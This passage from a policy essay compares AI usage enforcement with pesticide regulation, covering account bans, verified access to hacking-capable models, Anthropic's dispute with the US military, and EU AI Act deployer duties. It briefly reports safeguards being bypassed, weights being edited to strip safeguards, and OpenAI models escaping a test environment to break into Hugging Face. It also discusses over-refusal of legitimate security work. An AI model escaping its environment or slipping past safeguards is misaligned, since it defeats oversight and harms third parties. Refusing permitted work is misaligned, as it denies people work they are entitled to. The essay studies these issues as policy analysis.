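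Newman and Sawicki would void some of these clauses and penalize companies that use many of them. They doubt that better notices would help much, citing a study in which 0.2 percent of internet users clicked through to the terms. Cynthia Wilson raised much the same doubt about pesticide labels before Congress made them binding.

### What a ban costs the user

The expected-penalty formula for Indiana farmers also applies to users of hosted models, with the loss of the account in place of the fine. A host knows which account sent each request and does not need a neighbor to complain, so the chance of catching a violator can be much higher than it is for spray drift. The loss to a violator who is caught varies far more. All the figures in this table are assumptions.

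| User | Chance that the host notices and acts | Cost of losing the account | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster who can open a new account in an hour | 80% | $50 | $40 |
| Small firm with a product built on the model | 5% | $60,000 | $3,000 |
| Fraudster running a downloaded model | 0% | $0 | $0 |

The first fraudster is sixteen times as likely to be caught as the Indiana farmer, but his expected penalty is $40, compared with the farmer's $50. The small firm, like the farmer, has a 5 percent chance of being caught, but it stands to lose far more than either of them because it would have to rebuild its product around another model. A ban therefore mainly deters the customers who have invested most in the service, and most of them probably never wanted to commit fraud.

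Bans do more than the expected penalty suggests, because closing an account also stops the next request. If the fraudster earns $100 a day and the host takes ten days to notice him, he makes $1,000 and spends $50 on a new account. If the host notices within half a day, he only breaks even. A host that wants to stop determined offenders should therefore gain more from detecting them faster than from penalizing them more harshly. The reverse is true in the farmer's case, where a slow investigation can still end in a fine.

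A ban also works better if the company can recognize the user when he returns. Anthropic forbids banned users to come back through another account and forbids anyone else to give them access, but it has to detect them to enforce those rules. Identity checks make detection easier. Google can restrict a person's whole Google account, which for many people would be far worse than losing a chatbot. A banned user can still switch to a competitor, as the corn growers could.

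The 80 percent in the table is also too high for requests that look innocent, such as one for a scam letter worded like a bank's. Indiana's inspectors usually start with a report of an injury, which the host doesn't have in these cases.

### Models that people download

The developer of a downloadable model has to rely on other people to report misuse. Meta lists an email address for reporting violations of its Llama policy. But while the neighbor of a sprayed field can send residue to a laboratory, the victim of a scam letter usually has no way of knowing which model wrote it. If Meta did identify the sender, it could end his license, but his copy of the model would still work.

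Safeguards trained into a model can later be removed. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which deleting just 3 percent of a model's weights was enough to do so.

Some developers barely try to control how people use their models. ConductAtlas reports that at least one DeepSeek model license lets anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. It also reports that another DeepSeek license lists forbidden uses, which anyone who passes the model on must include in their own license. But Henderson and Lemley point out that people regularly repost models with the terms changed or missing.

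A person who downloads a model without its license has not agreed to the developer's policy, so the policy does not bind him, though other laws still do. Federal pesticide law, by contrast, bans misuse by any person, so it still applied to whoever used the pesticide that someone sold in a milk jug without its label.

Many people cannot run a large model themselves, so they pay another company to host it. That company sees their requests and could enforce its own rules, but it may not. Henderson and Lemley found one service hosting the image model Stable Diffusion that had no terms anywhere on the page.

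Meta now offers Muse Spark on its servers, where Meta can cut off a user, and Muse Glimmer as a download that people can run on their own machines.

Someone banned by Anthropic or OpenAI can therefore download another company's model and carry on with no developer watching. A US law against releasing weights would not apply to a foreign developer such as DeepSeek. How much switching models weakens the ban depends on what the user wants to do and how capable the downloaded model is. A weaker model may not be good enough for misuse that depends on the newest abilities, such as finding flaws in well-defended software. The difference hardly matters for scam letters and fake reviews, which much older models could write.

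## Verified access to AI models with hacking ability

Since early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have limited their best models for finding and exploiting software flaws to users they have vetted. These access programs are the closest equivalent in AI to the rules for restricted-use pesticides, but the companies do most of the vetting themselves and can monitor what approved users do afterwards.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that can let an outsider break in, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. A bank's security team may ask a model to find vulnerabilities in the bank's app so the team can fix them, and to write exploits that prove a vulnerability is serious. A thief may ask for the same things, so it helps to know who is asking.

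### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic chose most of the participants itself, but people who maintain open-source software could apply.

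In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members it could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

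By then the first members had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and verifying, reporting and fixing them had become the bottleneck. In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### Fable 5 and the rerouted requests

On June 9 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Glasswing members got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request to Fable 5. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. A pesticide company might similarly sell a diluted product to the public and keep the concentrate for professionals.

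Three days after the release, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both versions. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both down for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, which suggests that the researchers had not reached the abilities the safeguards are mainly meant to block. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Fable 5 came back on July 1.

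By late 2026 Anthropic was selling newer versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in the same way. Mythos remains available only to vetted security and life-science users, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In October Anthropic replaced invitation with application for most security users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

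Individuals and organizations can apply for Defense Access, which covers defensive work such as analyzing malware and responding to break-ins. An individual shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the work. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

Red Team Access is for organizations that attack systems with the owner's permission to test them. An in-house team must show that its employer has a real security program and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also give evidence of skill, such as professional certificates, published research or a redacted test report. Up to 75 people can use this tier, and the organization must attest that it runs background checks.

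Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and is limited to 25 people per organization. Anthropic and the US government review each application together. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for current models.

Anthropic may turn down an organization that mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers, or one operating where someone could compel it to hand over access. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or election interference.

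Anthropic normally keeps Mythos users' requests and answers for 30 days, and people review what its automated systems flag. Some customers are exempt from this storage. Anthropic can withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It can also remove customers who sell a service built on the program without approval.

### OpenAI's trusted access

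OpenAI began its verified-access program in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April, it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was admitting about 40 organizations (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026).

The program is now part of the Daybreak product line and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue, for individuals and organizations, reduces refusals on some general models during defensive work. Daybreak Red gives approved organizations access to models trained specifically for hacking tasks. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, came out in November and requires separate approval. The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026) reports that Google also has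 a restricted model for trusted defenders.

An individual applying to OpenAI for access must be an adult with a paid account and pass a government ID check. Since October 1, individuals must also sign in with a physical security key, which makes it harder for a thief to take over an approved account. Organizations describe their security skills and the work they want to do. OpenAI's enterprise terms make these answers part of the contract, so a company that lies about its purpose has probably breached it.

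Individuals can lose access by removing their security key. They can reapply, but OpenAI does not promise to let them back in. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. After making a technical error, the company removed some Daybreak Blue users, apologized, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

### How this compares with certification

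| | Certified pesticide applicator | Anthropic's program | OpenAI's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | State agency, under a plan that EPA approves | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | OpenAI |
| Proof of skill | Written exam for commercial applicators; training can be enough for farmers | Description of work for the lowest tier; certificates or past work for many Red Team applicants | Description of skills and planned work |
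| What it opens | Restricted-use pesticides | Mythos, and fewer blocks on other models | Fewer refusals; hacking models for Red |
| Record of use | Mainly the applicator's own records | Usually 30 days of requests and answers | OpenAI's monitoring |
| Effect of losing it | No dealer may sell to him for his own use | No effect at OpenAI | No effect at Anthropic |
| If refused | State rules apply | May reapply after seven days | May reapply in some cases |

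Neither company runs a public exam, though some of the certificates that Anthropic accepts require passing an exam set by a private body. Neither program gives its members a government license. Neither company mentions a shared list of people it has removed, and a tester whom OpenAI expels can still apply to Anthropic.

Unlike pesticide regulators, AI companies can monitor use continuously. Nobody who sold methyl bromide to Terminix's branch manager could see where he used it, but a company hosting a model could notice within hours that a firm approved to protect a hospital was attacking a casino.

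It could also be wrong about the casino, which may have hired the firm. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that they have permission for each test, but a team could easily give a false confirmation. Checking it would mean contacting the system's owner.

### Defenders who get blocked

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 rerouted fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. The security-testing firm CovertSwarm wrote in *Claude Fable 5* that, for people in its field, "that 5% is the job". The rate for security workers could be much higher than the average. If 2 percent of all sessions were security work and the classifiers rerouted every one of them, those sessions would add only 2 percentage points to the overall rate.

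Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security workers, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response and basic forensics. Anthropic warns that people doing routine security tasks should expect high rates of rerouting, and it calls the safeguards deliberately cautious.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests for advanced tasks such as building exploit chains. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 percent of them for ordinary users and 2.0 percent for Daybreak Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 percent. Blue made little difference because it removes filters outside the model, while the model itself still refuses most such requests.

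These figures show how much more the top tier allows, but they don't measure false refusals, since a company should refuse some of those requests from an unverified user. Neither company has published the share of legitimate security workers it blocks. Both companies say approved applicants may still run into refusals.

### Misuse by approved users

A search found no public case of an approved user attacking someone with these models. That is weak evidence that approved users behave well, because the companies hold the logs and decide what to publish, and most of the programs are less than a year old.

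In the best-known breach, a small group in a private online forum began using Mythos Preview without Anthropic's approval on the day the company announced it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reported that one member was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access two weeks later. Perfect vetting of customers would not necessarily have prevented this breach.

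An honest user can also do damage, because these models act with some independence. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and code. OpenAI then included a simulation of the incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training to teach the model to stay within the systems its user names, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026). Verifying users does little to prevent this kind of damage, just as certifying pesticide applicators does little to prevent damage from dicamba vapor.

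### How long the restriction can last

After EPA restricted methyl parathion, nobody could lawfully sell an unrestricted version. Restrictions on an AI model lose their value much sooner because other developers catch up. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. By that forecast, the protection would end between December 2026 and June 2027.

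Some abilities had already spread to weaker models. One that matched Fable 5's findings in the Amazon report was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. Blocking a request on Fable may therefore achieve little when the user can take it to another model. Those findings were routine defensive work, though, so they don't show that a downloadable model could match Mythos at its best.

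Restriction therefore gives defenders time to fix flaws. A flaw that a Glasswing member found in April and fixed in June can't hurt customers who have installed the update in 2027, however many people have a capable model by then. A flaw that is still waiting to be fixed is about as dangerous as one the member never found, so the case for restricted access depends heavily on how quickly members patch.

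### Whether companies should do the checking

Companies can approve people quickly. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. Companies can also adjust the rules as models change. Anthropic went from a hand-picked group to three tiers in six months, while EPA and the states have spent nearly ten years on the 2017 applicator rule.

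Companies also know their models best. If Anthropic is right about the Amazon report, the government shut down a widely used product over abilities that weaker models already had. This is Anthropic's own account, but government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed they were very strong.

However, a private company decides who may defend themselves with the best tools, and its first choices were mostly large organizations. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* argues that the need for approval and a "hefty wallet" widened the gap between security's haves and have-nots. The price of Mythos has since fallen from $50 to $40 per million tokens (pieces of words) that the model writes. In June, Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need access to the most advanced tools.

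The monitoring that makes these programs safer also lets the company see its customers' work. In late October OpenAI told individual Daybreak Blue users that it would use their sessions "to improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing data. Some users feared that OpenAI would train products to compete with them. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told CyberScoop that users could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. State pesticide inspectors, by contrast, don't compete with the farmers they inspect.

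Applicants refused by either program have no outside body to appeal to. This matters more as access becomes necessary for the job, since a testing firm without these models may lose clients to one that has them.

Public licensing could address this, but nobody seems to have worked out a detailed scheme for these users. The proposal for an AI driver's license covers users of advanced systems in general. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing, and it wants regulation of how developers release powerful models, but neither of Anthropic's ideas would license users. The government's role in reviewing Specialized Access is closer to licensing, though Anthropic still runs the program.

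An agency could license security testers, keep a list of those it had suspended and hear appeals, and leave the monitoring to AI companies. It would not have to keep up with every new model, because it would be judging people. But many defenders work abroad, and a US agency would have difficulty checking, for example, a foreign water company's testers.

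## The US military's use of Claude and the dispute over its terms

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, was a far more powerful customer than a security tester, whom Anthropic can expel with almost no harm to itself. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on how the Department could use Claude. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and the Department then excluded Claude from its own systems. In August a federal court in California ruled most of these measures unlawful, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion from the Department's systems.

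### Two uses the terms ruled out

Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Department of Defense has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

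These partners accepted looser terms than ordinary customers did. By January 2026 the terms allowed the Department to analyze foreign intelligence and to conduct offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", roughly meaning attacks that a machine carries out without a person deciding on them.

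Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained both bans to the Department by email. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic should know more than its customers about how reliable Claude is, but a software company has no special authority on whether surveillance law has fallen behind, which is a political judgment.

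### The demand and the ban

In the fall of 2025 the Department wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Department contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Department would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government and its contractors. Or Hegseth might invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later noted that invoking the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, not as a threat to it.

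Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every agency to stop using its technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here."

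By refusing, Anthropic risked losing an agreement worth at most $200 million. It estimated that the full set of measures could have cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, at least ten times as much. The customer usually has more to lose when an AI company closes an ordinary account, but here the customer could do far more damage to the seller.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two procurement statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. It sued in both on March 9. Lin blocked the measures on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

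Lin also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns what "an adversary" might do to sabotage or subvert a system. The Department had first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. By the summer it had largely abandoned that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. It now argued mainly that it could not trust the company. Lin accepted that the Department could buy its AI from any company it chose.

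The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war. At the May hearing, Karen LeCraft Henderson, one of the three judges, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

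On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic had argued that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 was meant for hostile states and other bad actors. The majority decided that motive was irrelevant and that the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

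Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant the law to cover deliberate, deceptive sabotage. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a certain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Department considers unreasonable. If she is right about the effect of that reading, sellers are safer with usage policies they can't enforce.

The two rulings cover different measures, so both can stand. Lin's ruling deals with the government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Claude out of the Department's information systems, even when a contractor would be using it. Soon after Lin's decision, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite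 court ruling*.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

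### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. His January order made "any lawful use" the standard wording for all of them. A vendor that accepts the clause sets no limits on the Department's use beyond those in law.

Suppose an intelligence office buys phone location records on millions of Americans from a data broker and wants an AI model to pick out people who attend protests. If the law lets the office buy and search those records without a warrant, the "any lawful use" clause permits the project. Anthropic's terms would have forbidden it. The clause also lets the Department loosen any limit set by its own policy rather than by statute.

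OpenAI announced a deal with the Department on February 27, hours after the government broke with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to his staff that day, Amodei wrote that the agreement was supposed to include a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". He had just lost the customer to a competitor, so he was not neutral. The court papers neither reproduce OpenAI's contract nor describe the layer. A filter that OpenAI ran itself could restrict the Department more than Anthropic's contractual ban did, but if the Department can switch it off, it adds little to the "any lawful use" clause. OpenAI's public usage policy requires approval for national security uses, but it does not settle how far the Department is restricted, because the Department has its own agreement.

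### What Anthropic could see

Lin found that Anthropic's terms for the Department were "a purely contractual limit". Once Anthropic supplies the model, the Department and its contractors control it. Anthropic cannot read the Department's requests, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov's monitor scores requests for risk, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic was therefore in nearly the same position as a pesticide manufacturer after the sale.

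The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after the ban, while the Department was still allowed to use Claude. The US military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and says that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. One of these tools, a targeting system called Maven built by the software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported in November.

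Maven was reportedly using Claude at the time. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude played in the strike, The Next Web reported. No published evidence shows that Claude chose the school or contributed to the mistake.

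Even if Claude did contribute, the Department may not have broken Anthropic's terms. The terms prohibited autonomous killing, and both the military and Amodei say a person makes the final decision. A tired officer who approves a list of targets without checking the intelligence would probably satisfy the rule. Similarly, dicamba could injure a neighbor's soybeans even when a farmer had obeyed every rule about wind.

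Anthropic's only remaining way to learn about a use of Claude was to ask, and the Department treated that as a threat too. In his memo recommending the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. He later explained that an Anthropic executive had commented to one of the Department's software vendors. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about ethics or about whether Claude could do the job. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

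A neighbor can see curled leaves and complain, but few outsiders can see what happens inside a classified system. The families in Minab could not have known which software the Americans were running. An inspector general with the right clearance could compare Claude Gov's risk scores, the requests and the officers' decisions, and would learn far more than Anthropic could from outside.

### Who should decide

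The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a war, but the public has no vote on Anthropic's terms. Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that "a company may criticize the government and decline its business", but he objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a system the military depends on. He also filed a brief supporting the Department.

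This kind of control could matter in battle, because terms such as "mass surveillance" are vague and someone has to interpret them. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Department would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond either ban. A commander couldn't wait for that permission during a missile attack. The Department also had some reason to worry about restrictions built into the model. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the record contains no evidence of bad faith, but a refusal during a battle could do harm before anyone fixed it.

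Anthropic's best argument is that it never tried to run the military. Amodei wrote that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic had tested Claude and thought it would fail at the job. An engineer who thinks a bridge can't carry tanks may likewise refuse to certify it, even if the army is entitled to drive tanks over bridges. If sellers can't refuse without risking their other business, the government will hear fewer honest warnings about what AI systems can't do.

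These arguments conflict less than the lawsuits suggest. If officials must control lawful military use, they need a supplier who accepts that, and they can drop one who doesn't. They also have a reasonable case for keeping contractors from building Claude into weapons or command systems. But this doesn't justify stopping a contractor from using Claude for its payroll, which Hegseth's February announcement would have done.

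### If the limits had been on a label

Under FIFRA, the Department of Defense has to follow pesticide labels like anyone else. The ban on misuse covers federal facilities, and the Act lets EPA exempt a federal agency in an emergency, which would be pointless if agencies weren't already bound. A crew spraying weeds on an Army base can't exceed the dose on the label just because the commander thinks it's necessary.

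A pesticide manufacturer can also do much of what Anthropic wanted. It chooses which uses to propose to EPA, and the Army normally may not spray a crop that the manufacturer has left off the label. The manufacturer doesn't have to persuade the Army that the use is unsafe or depend on the Army's goodwill. In an emergency the Army would ask EPA, not the manufacturer, for an exemption, which would answer Michael's complaint about having to call a company for permission.

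Copying this for military AI would solve less than it seems to, though, because an AI agency's leaders would work for the president, as EPA's do. In February 2026 the president wanted the restrictions gone, and such an agency would probably have approved "all lawful uses" or exempted the Department. Congress could avoid that by writing the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into a statute instead of leaving them to an agency's discretion. The limits would then bind the Department whichever company supplied the model, and a contract for "any lawful use" would no longer allow what Congress had prohibited.

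## The EU AI Act's duty to follow the provider's instructions

The EU AI Act will require organizations that use high-risk AI systems in their work to follow the provider's instructions, and national authorities will be able to fine those that don't. No other AI rule comes as close to a binding pesticide label. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duty to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The duty would not have settled a dispute like Anthropic's with the US military, because the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

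### What a deployer must do

Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, and a deployer uses the system in its own work. High-risk systems include AI safety components in products such as medical devices, and systems used in certain sensitive areas. Employment is one of those areas, according to a European Commission statement in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC.

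The main duty, in Article 26, requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that they use a high-risk system according to its instructions (European Commission, *Article 26*). This is less strict than FIFRA, which makes no exception for honest mistakes. A hospital that had trained its staff and checked its logs could argue that it had met its duty even if one nurse used the software on the wrong patients.

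Deployers must also assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system. They must monitor how it runs and keep its logs for at least six months. If they identify a serious incident, they must tell the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

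A deployer with reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed must stop using it and report the problem. FIFRA's ban on misuse imposes no similar duty on a farmer whose dicamba evaporates after lawful spraying.

For police facial recognition, the Act adds its own rules to the provider's instructions. Officers who search recorded footage for a suspect generally need authorization from a judge or an independent administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. They must document each use in the case file and report to regulators every year. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

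### What the instructions contain

Article 13 requires instructions that deployers can understand. They must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the conditions that could reduce that accuracy, and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well the system works for particular groups of people. AI usage policies rarely include such information.

A system's "intended purpose" depends on the provider's sales materials, statements and technical documentation as well as the instructions, according to the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act. A provider therefore can't easily rule out a use in the manual while its salespeople promote it.

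The Act also accounts for people who do not follow the instructions. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behavior. The provider must describe the risks of such misuse in the instructions and design human oversight to reduce them.

### A hiring tool used for layoffs

Suppose a retailer buys a program that ranks applicants for shop jobs. In the instructions, the provider says it tested the program only on job applications and that nobody should use it on current employees. The retailer uses it to rank its current employees anyway, and lays off the 50 lowest-ranked.

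Once the duty applies, the retailer will probably have broken Article 26. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor. For large companies, the limit is the higher figure. For small and medium-sized ones, it is the lower, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A retailer with €2 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a firm with €5 million in turnover up to €150,000. Even the smaller fine is dozens of times the most that EPA can fine a farmer.

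The provider may share the blame. If it could have foreseen that customers would use the program on current staff, it had to warn them of the risks. If the provider's brochure promoted the program for "workforce planning", the retailer could argue that it had used the program as intended. A provider that learns its system poses a risk must also investigate and inform the authorities.

Article 25 treats anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts their own name on it, as its provider, which brings far more responsibility. If the retailer retrained the program on its personnel files, it would probably have to document the new version, assess whether it complies with the Act and register it. EU law in effect lets users lawfully depart from the instructions if they take on the provider's duties, whereas a farmer who wants to spray an unlisted crop has no such option.

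The same can happen with a product that was never high-risk. If the retailer sets up a general chatbot to rank its staff, it gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose and probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's developer must then normally supply documentation, technical access and information about known failures. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, also made developers liable to fines if they don't.

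But the developer owes none of this help if it has "clearly specified" that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. So a sentence in a company's terms could matter more in Europe than in the United States. That sentence would leave the retailer with all of a provider's duties and no right to the information it needs to meet them. The exception also gives developers a reason to ban high-risk uses on paper, whether or not they intend to enforce the ban.

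The 50 employees would get nothing from a fine and would have to sue under other laws, such as employment or discrimination law. They might at least find out what happened, because employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. But a retailer that ignores the instructions may also skip the notice.

Logs would help an investigator prove the case, but the six-month minimum for keeping them is short. Indiana took six months to fine the Newburgh farmer, and it was still working on the La Porte case after almost two years. A European authority that moved as slowly could find that the retailer had lawfully deleted the logs.

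### Where the duty falls short of a label

Regulators review pesticide labels line by line, but they don't review most AI instructions that way. The provider writes the instructions and, for hiring tools and most other systems in the sensitive areas, also assesses its own compliance. Among those areas, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, currently need outside assessors. Authorities can demand a provider's documentation later.

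A provider could therefore write instructions that mainly protect itself. If the manual requires a trained manager to spend 20 minutes reviewing each application and the retailer receives 3,000, the reviews would take 1,000 hours. The retailer would almost certainly rush or skip some of them, and the provider could blame it for any mistake. The Ninth Circuit expected EPA to consider whether people could follow dicamba's instructions before it was sold, but nobody has to do this for AI instructions. The Act does require systems that people can "effectively" oversee, though, and an authority could rely on that requirement after the sale.

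Unlike FIFRA, the AI Act also exempts people who use the product only for personal, non-professional purposes. A father who used the retailer's program to choose a babysitter would probably have no duty under the Act to follow the manual.

The Act regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, mainly by requiring their developers to document them. According to the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA, 2024), developers must provide technical documentation on the model and information for companies that build it into their own systems. Both must include the model's acceptable-use policy, but the Act neither requires ordinary users to follow that policy nor sets a standard for what it must prohibit.

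### Sixteen more months

The duties for systems in the sensitive areas were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved them to December 2, 2027, and moved the rules for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The EU published the change nine days before the first deadline, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026).

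Lawmakers said they gave companies more time mainly because the technical standards companies were meant to follow were late, and because governments had missed their deadlines for putting in place the national authorities meant to enforce the rules.

Guidance is also late. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, cover which systems count as high-risk. They are not binding, and they leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. The law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that the guidance industry had been asking for arrived in the same week as the delay.

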